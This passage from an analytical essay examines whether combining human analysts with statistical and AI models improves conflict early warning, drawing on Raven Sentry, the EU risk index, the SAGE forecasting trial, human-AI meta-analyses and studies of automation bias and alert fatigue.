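It is also unclear what the experts added. Aras and Westlake write that an ordinary machine learning approach produced nothing meaningful because it had no known vulnerability levels to learn from, but they give no score for it. Nor do they compare the pilot with the same models using features that no expert had selected, or with forecasts by the experts alone. Even repeating last year's figure might have done well. If 37 percent of adults can read one year and 38 percent the next, the error is less than 3 percent.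 The pilot shows that experts and data scientists can build a forecast together where data are scarce, but without a controlled comparison it provides no evidence that the combination was more accurate than either would have been alone.

In April 2025, Aras and Westlake corrected only the article's funding statement. The original stated that UNAMA and UNDP had both approved publication, and the corrected version names only UNAMA. The accuracy figures did not change.

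### Verifying reports

Hart named disinformation and growing political control of the media as the main obstacles to reliable monitoring. Independent local reporting has also declined in some regions because of funding cuts and crackdowns. This makes the remaining sources more important, and some of them are parties to the fighting. ACLED accepts reports from defence ministries and armed groups under certain conditions.

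ACLED's three rounds of review give limited protection against false reports. They include a check for general accuracy, but much of their purpose is to ensure that two researchers would code the same report in the same way. Careful researchers can code a false report consistently, and they need information from another source to discover that it is false.

If a militia's online channel reports that herders have burned down a school in Karvane, and six news sites repeat the story, software that counts sources may treat it as well confirmed. A researcher who knows the region may recognise that all six sites copied the same channel, and can ask someone in the village whether the school is still standing. If the phone network is down, she can only mark the report as uncertain. If her contacts are all farmers, she may believe the militia's account.

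Hart's answer is to build direct relationships with local journalists, aid organisations and conflict monitoring groups, including in places where the press has become unreliable. These contacts can also report attacks that the media left out, which checking published stories would not reveal. Such networks take a lot of money and staff time, and Hart gave no figures for how many false reports they catch. The argument that people detect disinformation is convincing when they have an independent source, but an analyst who only rereads the articles the software has processed has much less of an advantage.

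A machine can compare thousands of stories and find copied wording much faster than a person can, which leaves people more time for phone calls.

### Adjusting and explaining a forecast

The European Union's system shows why a person may need to explain a model's score. Its statistical model, the Global Conflict Risk Index, covers 140 countries over the next four years. According to the Joint Research Centre's *The Global Conflict Risk Index and EU conflict Early Warning*, the model multiplies the probability of violent conflict by its likely intensity in battle deaths. In a simplified example, a country with a 10 percent chance of a war that kills 5,000 people and one with a 50 percent chance of a war that kills 1,000 would both score 500, though an official would prepare for them quite differently.

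Country experts supply the missing detail and add what they know about recent events. They can do this without changing the model's score, so the EU can keep the forecast and the judgement separate and check later which was closer to the truth. If an analyst changes 14 percent to 25 percent in a spreadsheet without keeping the old figure, the EU can no longer make that comparison.

She may explain why the model produced 14 percent for Karvane (the miscounted brawl) or why Karvane is dangerous (the rally). Knowing about the rally is more useful to a mediator, but it doesn't make the model's reasoning any sounder. A well-written account of a district may make a number that came from a counting error seem more credible.

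According to NUPI's brief on climate-related conflict, developers can explain reasonably well how a random forest works but cannot fully reconstruct how it arrived at a particular forecast. The brief describes such models as less suitable for high-stakes decisions for this reason, and says decision-makers will probably find them hard to trust. Schvitz and colleagues report that participants at the 2025 EU workshop thought combining models with qualitative analysis and expert judgement could strengthen trust, though nobody there measured whether it does.

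Another solution, and the other sense of "hybrid", is to pair an opaque model with a readable one, with or without human review. In the United Nations University's *From Black Box to Watchtower* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala proposes using the opaque model to find the places at risk and the readable one to produce reasons in the form of rules.

One of Marwala's candidates for the readable model is rough set theory, which sorts cases by whether the known facts determine the outcome. Suppose the only facts recorded about past districts are whether they had a drought and whether they had recent clashes. If violence followed in every district that had both, the method classes a new district with both as certain to see violence. If violence followed in only some of the districts with drought alone, these facts don't determine the outcome, and such districts form a boundary region. Marwala considers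 this region the most important output because it shows analysts where to look more closely. He adds fuzzy logic, which expresses a condition such as "high tension" as a matter of degree.

A diplomat can read a rule of this kind and dispute it, which she cannot do with a bare probability. Marwala offers an argument but does not test a paired system on conflict data. The rule from the readable model also may not be why the opaque model raised the alarm.

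### Deciding whether to warn

In 2019 the United States was withdrawing troops and surveillance aircraft from Afghanistan, and its intelligence staff in Kabul had fewer people to watch for attacks. The staff built a model called Raven Sentry to predict insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres, ideally at least 48 hours ahead. The fullest account is *Raven Sentry* (Spahr, 2024). Spahr took part in the project as chief of staff of the intelligence directorate, so he knows it well but is not neutral.

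Analysts shaped the model from the start by breaking down past attacks into sequences of events, using patterns that went back to the war against the Soviet army in the 1980s. They searched press databases for attacks on government centres, then gathered satellite images and social media posts from the several weeks before each one, covering nearby mosques, meeting places and infiltration routes. They typed much of this into spreadsheets by hand. They also gave the model background conditions under which attacks were more likely: a temperature above 40 degrees Fahrenheit (about 4 degrees Celsius), a moon less than 30 percent lit and no rain.

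The model monitored 17 commercial sources of geographic data along with news and other public information. Unusual movement along an old infiltration route raised its risk estimate, as did a political gathering that might be a target. It usually took several such anomalies to cross the warning threshold. The output included a place and a period, such as the provincial centre of Jalalabad from 1 to 12 July, and could also include an expected death toll, for example 41, with a range of 27 to 55.

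Before the alerts reached commanders, analysts checked that the incoming data were sound, reviewed the results and wrote a weekly report on which Afghan government centres were at greater risk. They treated the model's output as raw reporting, like a tip from a source, and compared it with classified imagery and intercepted communications. Staff then used the warnings to decide where to send surveillance and strike aircraft. A mediator would have had little use for this system, although it also aimed to protect the centres from attack.

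New analysts arrived regularly, and the team taught them the system's weaknesses so they would not trust it blindly. Spahr worried about automation bias, but how often reviewers actually catch a machine's mistakes is a separate question. He also expected opponents to learn to feed such systems false data. The comparison with classified sources would then be the main protection, because an insurgent who can fake social media posts may not also be able to fake an intercepted radio call.

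In October 2020 the analysts judged that Raven Sentry had reached about 70 percent accuracy, a figure Spahr does not define. In testing, the model warned of more than 41 attacks in five violent provinces, mostly over 48 hours in advance, but Spahr does not say how many warnings it issued. For 41 attacks, its precision (the share of warnings followed by an attack) would be 68 percent with 60 warnings and 7 percent with 600. The team had tuned the model to accept some false alarms.

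Long warning periods make the accuracy even harder to interpret. If insurgents attacked a town at random, once every 20 days on average, about 45 percent of 12-day periods would contain an attack, so a 12-day warning issued without any skill would be right about that often.

Raven Sentry ran full-time only from October 2020 until the war ended in August 2021. Spahr concludes that it made analysts more efficient but could not replace them, and that teaming people with the machine worked best. He reports no trial of either the model or the analysts working alone, so his conclusion is an experienced participant's opinion.

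### Local context

Raven Sentry illustrates what local people can add. Afghan partners told the American analysts about warning signs the Americans would not have recognised. The team tracked signs such as shopkeepers closing a market early and worshippers staying away from a mosque, both of which can mean residents expect an attack. An outsider looking at satellite images would first have to know what a normal market day looks like. The team also kept all its inputs unclassified, partly so that it could share the results with its Afghan partners.

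Spahr does not report how the model performed without the Afghan indicators, so the size of their contribution is unknown. The mechanism is still plausible, and NUPI gives another example from around Lake Turkana in Kenya, where the Water, Peace and Security partnership built a dashboard that combines data on rainfall, soil moisture and past conflict with locally collected information on the state of water points. Rainfall data alone could also miss the political causes of a water shortage, such as a government's decision to build a dam.

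Experts can still choose poor indicators. In the UNDP pilot, the financial and essential-service components scored much lower than the other two. Aras and Westlake suggest that the data may have been poor, the features may not have matched real conditions, or the experts' framework may have left something out. They recommend asking field experts and other stakeholders for feedback. UNDP's specialists knew their subjects but not necessarily each province, and community monitors may know things that neither the specialists nor the field experts do.

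### Who answers for a warning

The accountability argument for human judgement is that somebody must be responsible for a warning, and a machine cannot be. Marwala writes that people cannot challenge, audit or own a score they cannot question, and that officials who act on outputs they don't understand are outsourcing their judgement. Aras and Westlake also present their approach as a way to keep "meaningful human control".

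Having a person in the system is not enough to achieve this. Suppose the analyst drops the alert for Karvane and four people die at the crossing. She made the decision, but her manager gave her nine districts to cover, the developers' software miscounted the brawl, and nobody had a contact in the town. Each of them can blame another. *When Mediators Need Machines (and Vice Versa)* (Hirblinger, 2022), a research agenda on AI in peace mediation, mainly argues that people and machines increasingly depend on each other. It calls for research into how agency is distributed between them and how these arrangements change who has power. In practice, that distribution can make it easier to blame the analyst for failures that began elsewhere, or to hold nobody responsible.

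Before Raven Sentry went into use, officials in Washington asked who would control its development, how units would use its output and who had the authority to approve it. An organisation can answer such questions for an automated system too. For example, a ministry that sets an alert threshold of 10 percent can publish it, name the official responsible and defend the choice afterwards. Human review adds a reason specific to the case, provided that the reviewer writes it down and has the authority to stop or send the alert.

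The EU comes fairly close to this arrangement. Its diplomatic service, the EEAS (2020), states that the goal of its early warning system is identifying underlying risks in time for preventive action, not "prediction". The EU says it has selected five or six priority countries a year since 2014. Bressan credits it with clearly marking where analysis ends and a political decision begins, which many designers of warning systems struggle to do. She also warns that excessive faith in forecasts reflects a hope that technology will solve political problems. However, the officials who choose the priority countries answer mainly to their superiors in Brussels, and people in those countries have far less opportunity to demand reasons.

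### From a forecast to grounds for action

Andreas Hirblinger, who also wrote the NUPI brief of 2026, accepts that data-driven methods have made early warning more accurate, but argues that they could make a timely response less likely. A good forecast provides what he calls epistemic certainty, or confidence about what will happen. People also need ontological and normative certainty before they act. He does not define these terms in the brief, but roughly, ontological certainty is a settled understanding of the situation and one's own part in it, and normative certainty is confidence about what would be right to do.

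Hirblinger thinks people acquire these through routines, ethical reflection and shared analysis, especially when those closest to the conflict take part. Technically demanding systems often move the work away from them. Specialists abroad produce the forecast, local responders receive a probability they didn't help produce, and everyone has fewer chances to work out together what it means. As a result, the forecast is better, but the people who would have to act on it are less prepared to do so. Where local staff lack the time or training to interpret the output, he expects AI to make responses harder or slower.

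The brief does not document a case in which a more accurate forecast delayed a response, so this part of the argument remains a hypothesis. Accuracy also matters, because an official who knows that six out of seven alerts are false has a sensible reason to wait. A better model would remove that reason. Governments and agencies can also settle the other questions in advance, as the UN humanitarian office did when it tied aid in the Philippines to a typhoon forecast. This works best when the right response is fairly obvious, as it is for typhoons, because families in a typhoon's path need much the same things everywhere.

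Suppose a much better model estimates a 90 percent chance of a deadly clash in Karvane. Sending police to the crossing might deter the clash, or might start it if the herders see the police as allies of the farmers. Cancelling the rally would restrict a candidate's right to campaign. Telling the herders to stay away would keep them safe but leave their animals without water in the dry season. Somebody still has to choose between these options, and the choice doesn't follow from the 90 percent estimate.

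## Whether people and models forecast better together

Neither Raven Sentry nor the Afghanistan pilot compared forecasts made by people and a model together with forecasts made by either alone. Forecasting researchers do make this comparison. They give some people a model's forecast and others none, ask everyone the same questions about the coming months, and score the answers once the outcomes are known. Most of the questions concern prices, elections or disease, so the results apply only indirectly to conflict early warning.

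### The Brier score

Many of these studies use the Brier score, which is the squared distance between a forecast and what happened:

$$B=\sum_i (p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability of outcome $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.

Suppose two analysts forecast whether there will be a deadly clash in Karvane this month. The bolder one gives it an 80 percent chance and the more cautious one 60 percent. If the clash happens, the bolder analyst scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 and the more cautious one 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. If there is no clash, they score 1.28 and 0.72. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.5 either way.

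Exaggerating a forecast worsens the score on average. An analyst who believes the chance is 70 percent can expect a score of 0.42 if she reports that figure and a worse score of 0.50 if she reports 90 percent. Some researchers count only one of the two outcomes, which halves the score, and others multiply it by 100, so scores from different studies may be on different scales.

### The SAGE trial

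IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to find out whether models could improve on crowds of human forecasters. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes the entry SAGE. From April to November 2019, 1,085 online workers answered 398 questions on subjects such as battle deaths, flu cases and the price of petrol in Nairobi. They earned $20 for each weekly session of at least five forecasts.

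The competition's organisers ran a control group of 538 people on a separate platform, without charts or model forecasts. The SAGE team randomly assigned the other 547 to three versions of its own platform. In the first, 190 people saw historical data and news. In the second, 158 people also saw a forecast from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that projects past patterns in data forward. In the third, 199 people saw all of this and could also change the model's settings or adjust its forecast. Charts and model forecasts existed for only 177 of the 398 questions, so the three groups worked under much the same conditions on more than half of the questions.

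Software combined the individual answers into one forecast per question each day. The best official SAGE combination had an average Brier score of 0.3065, about 10 percent lower than the best control combination's 0.3398. Cohen's d was 0.126, which is very small by the usual conventions and means that the gap between the averages was about an eighth of the typical spread in scores.

Models contributed less to this lead than the comparison suggests. The team estimated that about 31 percent of it came from a better method of averaging, which would have improved the control group's forecasts too. Adding the SAGE participants' forecasts accounted for about another 66 percent, and adding the models' own forecasts accounted for the last 3 percent. Models may also have contributed indirectly, because some SAGE participants had seen one. But the combined forecast also included the control group's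 forecasts, so it drew on about twice as many people as the forecast it beat. The published breakdown does not separate the benefit of a larger crowd from the benefit of seeing a model.

On questions for which the team's strongest model was available, a crowd that could see model forecasts scored 6 percent better than one that could not. Adding a model's forecasts to the average improved scores by another 2 to 3 percent. None of these effects was statistically significant on its own.

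The table shows individual results. The team rescaled the scores so that zero is the average score for a question and lower is better. A quarter of scores were at or below the figure in the last column.

| What people saw | Mean | Median | Best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither charts nor models (control) | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Historical data | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Data and a model forecast | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
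| Data and an adjustable forecast | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The typical forecaster did best in the control group, which saw no model forecasts. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that model forecasts helped only skilled forecasters, who on questions with charts scored −0.618 when they saw the model and −0.545 in the control group (lower is better). Letting people adjust the forecast brought no clear further benefit, and they rarely did so. Training seems to have mattered more. Participants who took a half-hour course on probability and on how far to trust a model did better afterwards than those who had only read articles about forecasting (d = 0.56).

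SAGE mainly compared hybrid forecasts with human-only forecasts. The trial provides only indirect evidence on whether people would improve on a good model, which is what an office that already has one needs to know. On 153 questions, two simple statistical models beat the average participant but did slightly worse than the best combination of forecasts from people who had seen no model. Adding models improved the crowd's forecasts a little, so the hybrid forecasts probably beat the models alone as well. But these models were easy to beat, because the rules prohibited tuning them by hand and new data sources sometimes arrived only hours before the questions opened. People would add less to a model that specialists had refined for years.

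Hybrid forecasting may help more by saving labour than by improving accuracy. When the team simulated a shortage of forecasters by removing participants at random, including a model prevented much of the loss in accuracy. In another simulation, the team dropped weak forecasters and capped the number of forecasts on popular questions. The remaining 38 percent of forecasts produced a score of 0.375, compared with 0.397 for the full set. An analyst covering nine districts might value the saved labour more than a slightly better score.

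### Averaging people and a model

SAGE's best method counted the model as eight average forecasters on questions with a suitable data series, and as four on other questions. Suppose the model puts the chance of a clash in Karvane at 14 percent, while three field monitors say 40 percent on average. With a weight of eight for the model, the combined forecast is

$$\frac{8\times 14+3\times 40}{8+3}\approx 21\%$$

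With 24 monitors it would be about 34 percent. The model therefore has the most influence where few people know the place. This limits the damage from one panicky report, but it can also outweigh the only person who has heard about the rally.

SAGE gave extra weight to recent forecasts, to people with good track records and to those who made frequent, small revisions. It also moved the combined forecast slightly away from 50 percent, because a crowd's average tends to be too cautious. This correction could be harmful in a warning system for rare events, because it moves forecasts that are below 50 percent towards zero. A fairly strong correction (raising the odds to the power of 1.5) would reduce a forecast of 14 percent to about 6 percent, which is below Karvane's alert threshold of 10 percent.

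Whether people see the model's forecast before giving their own also matters. *Operational Collective Intelligence of Humans and Machines* (Gurney, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of people estimating company earnings. Access to public information improved individual estimates but made the crowd's estimate worse, because people gave too little weight to what they knew privately. A monitor in Karvane who sees the official 14 percent might likewise keep quiet about the rally, so it is probably safer to collect the monitors' forecasts before showing them the model's.

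Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested a rule that keeps the judgements separate. A person and a model each answer yes or no. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. If each person is right with probability $h$, the model is right with probability $m$, and their errors are independent, the rule is right with probability

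$$A=hm+h^2(1-m)+h(1-h)m$$

If each person is right 70 percent of the time and the model 80 percent, a majority vote of two people and the model is right about 83 percent of the time. That is better than the model alone or a majority vote of three people, which is right 78 percent of the time. But if the model is right 90 percent of the time, the mixed vote is right only 87 percent of the time, because two mistaken people can outvote the model.

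The team applied the rule to existing data, including 52 SAGE questions and 422 from ForecastBench, a public test that compares human and AI forecasters. On the SAGE questions, the rule beat the three-person majority by about 10 percentage points and needed 28 percent fewer human judgements. On ForecastBench, it beat the majority by about 4 points. But it did worse than the machine alone on both, and on all four other datasets, which covered skin cancer, deepfake videos and criminal rearrest. This is consistent with the SAGE result, in which a large and carefully weighted crowd did slightly better than the models, but a warning office is more likely to have two analysts than several hundred forecasters.

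### Comparing the pair with its better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is similar to Cohen's d but corrects for small samples.

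The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). A developer can therefore truthfully report that AI helped the analysts even if the AI would have done better without them.

When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination 69 percent. In the same experiment, people identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation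 of its answer made no significant difference on average.

Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to how any one office would do. In over 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned some subtasks to people and others to AI in advance. Those combinations did better on average than people or AI alone, but with so few results this could be chance.

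People may also have had too little opportunity to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants were told the correct answer after each case. People and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone when participants got this feedback (effect size 0.12) and worse when they didn't (−0.17), though the difference between the conditions is uncertain. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). None of the papers varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the papers may explain these results.

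Conflict analysts get very little feedback of this kind. At a base rate of 1 percent a month, a district has an outbreak about once every eight years.

### Forecasters with language models

People can discuss a question with a language model, which they could not do with SAGE's charts. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested language-model assistants with 991 people in November 2023. Participants forecast six quantities for the end of that year, including the number of refugees and migrants arriving in Europe by sea. Two groups had assistants built on GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model. The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to make forecasts.

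People using an assistant instructed to forecast well had an average error 24 percent lower than the control group's. For those using an assistant told to be overconfident and ignore base rates, it was 28 percent lower. Surprisingly, then, the deliberately bad assistant helped about as much as the good one. One question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network strongly influenced this result. Without it, error was 41 percent lower with the good assistant and 29 percent lower with the bad one, but the team decided to remove the question only after seeing the data.

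The study had no group of people working without AI and did not score the AI alone, so it shows that a strong assistant was better than a weak one, but not whether the people added anything. Schoenegger and colleagues expected human partners to add less as models improved. They cited chess, where they said a human could make the key difference only between about 1994 and 2004.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), a small pilot, includes the missing comparisons. It analysed 77 people who worked in teams of three but entered their own forecasts. They answered questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on future events. Ming takes the squared error for one outcome of each question and multiplies it by 100, so always answering 50 percent scores 25.

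| Who forecast | People | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 35 | 14.7 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | none | 5.5 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| Polymarket's own odds | not applicable | 3.5 |

The 42 AI users averaged about 13.6, barely better than people alone and far worse than the AI alone. The nine who reasoned back and forth with the AI scored better than any of the four models, but their lead over the models' average was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). These nine also scored higher than other AI users on intellectual humility, curiosity and perspective-taking.

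The evidence for these working styles is weak. Ming assigned people to the styles afterwards, based on how they had worked, and two of the groups had only nine members each. Teammates also discussed the questions, so their forecasts were not independent. Still, the worst results came from people who formed a view first and then consulted the machine, which is close to how the analyst in Karvane works when she writes the warning herself. A larger trial would need to assign people to that routine at random to find out whether it causes the poor results.

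### Contests between people and AI

Much of this research used models that are now obsolete. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The bots trailed by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had narrowed to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and to 0.26 that summer, when it was not statistically significant (p = 0.935).

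Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. Averaging forecasts from more bots did not help, because most bots were much weaker than the best ones. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals. Anyone combining forecasts therefore has to choose which human and machine forecasts to include.

The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and AI systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot run by Metaculus placed 37th out of 551 in summer 2025. On 20 August 2026, a bot led the summer Cup and a human was second, according to a leaderboard reproduced in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). When the contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two places. AFP reported that no AI had won it before. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with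 the best people on social and political questions, but he now considers them close.

ForecastBench provides similar evidence. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments. But on questions taken from prediction markets, the benchmark gives its forecasters the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench reliably beat that price. A good score on those questions may therefore partly reflect the bettors' knowledge.

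These contests compare people with machines, so they do not measure how well the two would forecast together, but they do change what an office should expect from a hybrid. In 2019 an ordinary model was about as accurate as a crowd of online workers, and each could correct some of the other's errors. But when a system matches the best professionals, an analyst who overrules it using news it has already processed will probably make its forecasts worse.

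### From general questions to districts at risk

Much less has been written about Karvane than about the subjects of most tournament questions. An AI system can search thousands of articles about an election or a company, but no newspaper has mentioned the rally at the crossing. The district has no betting market either, so neither an analyst nor an AI system can start from a well-informed price.

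Poor data held back SAGE's models even on better-documented subjects, and Benjamin and colleagues blame it for most of the poor model forecasts. Technical faults in the team's own data platform introduced many errors into the event counts it derived from ACLED, and tracing such faults meant rebuilding a series by hand from its source. Gurney and colleagues likewise say this kind of forecasting requires data that are accessible, well structured and nearly free of errors, and many districts at risk of violence lack such data.

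Poor records also distort the scoring of forecasts. Tournament questions have answers that somebody will publish, such as a closing price, but attacks can go unrecorded. A monitor who correctly predicts an unrecorded attack gets a bad score.

Because outbreaks are rare, the Brier score, like the CRPS, leaves little room for improvement. If conflict breaks out in 10 of 1,000 peaceful districts, a forecaster who gives every district a zero chance has an average Brier score of 0.020. SAGE's lead over its control group was 0.033, which is larger than that whole score, so improvements like its 10 percent do not carry over to outbreaks.

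The accuracy argument for human judgement is therefore stronger for new outbreaks of violence than for wars already under way. Where a model forecasts an ongoing war well, the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found suggests that letting people change the forecast will often make it less accurate. Models are weak at forecasting the start of violence, and a local monitor may know something that no dataset contains. Here, combining the two could produce better forecasts than either alone, but only if monitors are better than the model at spotting outbreaks. An office would have to measure whether they are, because knowing more about a place does not guarantee a better forecast.

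SAGE comes closest of these trials to testing conflict alerts, because some of its questions were about battle deaths. Its results did not differ consistently by topic. But participants estimated probabilities for questions the organisers had chosen, and did not have to decide which of many quiet districts warranted an alert.

A direct test would compare alerts from a model alone, from analysts alone and from the two together, and would count outbreaks separately from continuing wars. To distinguish reliably between a recall of 80 percent and one of 90 percent, researchers would need about 200 outbreaks in each group. If 1,000 districts were split between just two groups and had 10 outbreaks a month in total, the test would take more than three years. Responders would also have to treat alerts from every group alike, because an alert that leads them to prevent an outbreak would count as a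 false alarm.

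## How human review of alerts fails

Until somebody runs such a test, an office can at least measure how often its own reviewers pass on false alerts and drop true ones. A model can make the same two kinds of error when it sorts districts.

The fully automated system in the earlier example sent 114 alerts in a month, 16 true and 98 false, and missed four of the 20 outbreaks. Suppose a careful reviewer keeps 90 percent of the true alerts and rejects 70 percent of the false ones. On average, she forwards 14.4 true alerts and 29.4 false ones. Precision rises from 14 to 33 percent, but recall falls from 80 to 72 percent because she rejects 1.6 true alerts. The table compares her with two worse reviewers.

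| Reviewer | True alerts kept | False alerts rejected | True alerts sent | False alerts sent | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | none | 16 | 98 | 14% | 80% |
| Careful | 90% | 70% | 14.4 | 29.4 | 33% | 72% |
| Deferential | 98% | 20% | 15.7 | 78.4 | 17% | 78% |
| Distrustful | 30% | 75% | 4.8 | 24.5 | 16% | 24% |

If $k$ is the share of true alerts she keeps and $s$ the share of false alerts she rejects, then

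$$\frac{\text{true alerts sent}}{\text{false alerts sent}}=\frac{16}{98}\times\frac{k}{1-s}$$

The last fraction measures how well the reviewer tells true alerts from false ones. It is 3 for the careful reviewer and about 1.2 for the other two. Those two have nearly the same precision, even though the distrustful one rejects most of the true alerts. A reviewer who decided each alert by coin toss would score 1, which would halve recall and leave precision unchanged. Sorting alerts cannot raise recall above 80 percent, because the model sent none for the other four outbreaks.

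Most experiments on reviewer behavior come from medicine, military training and online work. They show how people make mistakes, but an early warning office can't assume its own reviewers will make them at the same rates.

### Accepting wrong alerts

Reviewers who defer to a system show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms, 12 of which carried a deliberately wrong rating from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of cases correctly when the AI was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Accuracy among very experienced radiologists also fell, from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

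Other experts have been better at resisting wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts made their own estimate from a tissue sample before they saw the AI's. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, a wrong suggestion led them to abandon a correct judgement. The rate would be higher if it counted only the cases in which the AI was wrong. In another 29, the AI's advice corrected a mistake, so it made slightly more of these yes-or-no judgements wrong than right. Time pressure did not make the experts abandon correct judgements more often, but their errors were larger when they did so under pressure.

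*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did something close to their real job. This is encouraging for conflict analysts, who usually care about the districts they cover. But the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work, so professional interest is not enough to prevent the bias.

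Human review seems to fail partly because correcting an AI takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and people who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer. In the Karvane office, accepting an alert takes one click, but questioning it may take an afternoon of phone calls.

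Reviewers can also rely too much on the absence of an alert. An analyst may stop checking a district that has none, which psychologists call an error of omission. Developers sometimes set a model to withhold predictions when its confidence is low, much as the Munich forecasting team suggested for conflict. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led them to miss more real cases. An early warning office that did the same would need to mark districts without a prediction as "no forecast", so that nobody assumes their risk is low.

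### Rejecting correct alerts

In 1988 the American warship *USS Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Researchers call such unwarranted distrust algorithm aversion.

Kahn and colleagues tested for both errors with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of its wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. When the AI was wrong in an easy round, members of the public followed its advice about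 18 percent of the time and cadets about 8 percent. These figures are adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make distrust the much bigger problem. This figure is probably too high, because it seems to include rounds in which the person already agreed with the AI. The 702 members of the public played five easy rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 1,560 rounds, close to the paper's total of 1,592. If so, people who were right the first time and kept their answer were counted as rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

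Their result on stated reliability is more useful. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when they had read that the adviser was thoroughly tested, and in 4.6 percent when they had read that it was still in testing. The public changed their answers almost equally often in both cases. The cadets' training may explain the difference between the groups, but the cadets were also better at the task from the start, and the researchers surveyed them three years after the public.

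It is less clear whether people treat a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites one study in which they did, even though the error rates were identical, and another in which bad advice did equal damage whether or not it was labelled as AI.

How often the machine is right probably matters more. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Conflict models predict continuing wars well and new ones poorly, so an analyst could easily learn to defer to the model about places at war and ignore it about places at peace. That would be roughly right on average, but the analyst would dismiss the few correct alerts about new wars.

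### A hundred false alarms a month

A reviewer who rejected all 114 alerts without reading them would be right 86 percent of the time. An analyst who has opened forty alerts and found nothing has good reason to check the next one less carefully. This decline in attention is called alert fatigue. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are a common reason people stop using an automated aid, but it does not report how often this happens.

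Reviewers can also have too many alerts to check properly. If a proper check takes two hours, including a call to somebody in the district, 114 alerts need 228 hours, or about one and a half full-time analysts. An analyst working alone will instead skim the headline and the score. Human overseers elsewhere are also often "on a tight schedule", according to Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan (Hindi 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). Schvitz and colleagues report that policymakers at the European Commission's 2025 workshop named lack of time among their main difficulties, and that many wanted more automation for this reason.

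### Overrides that add bias

A reviewer who disagrees with the machine may be correcting an error or applying her own prejudice. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, gives the example of American judges who receive a computed risk score for each defendant and can override it. Their overrides have often done harm, including by treating Black defendants more severely.

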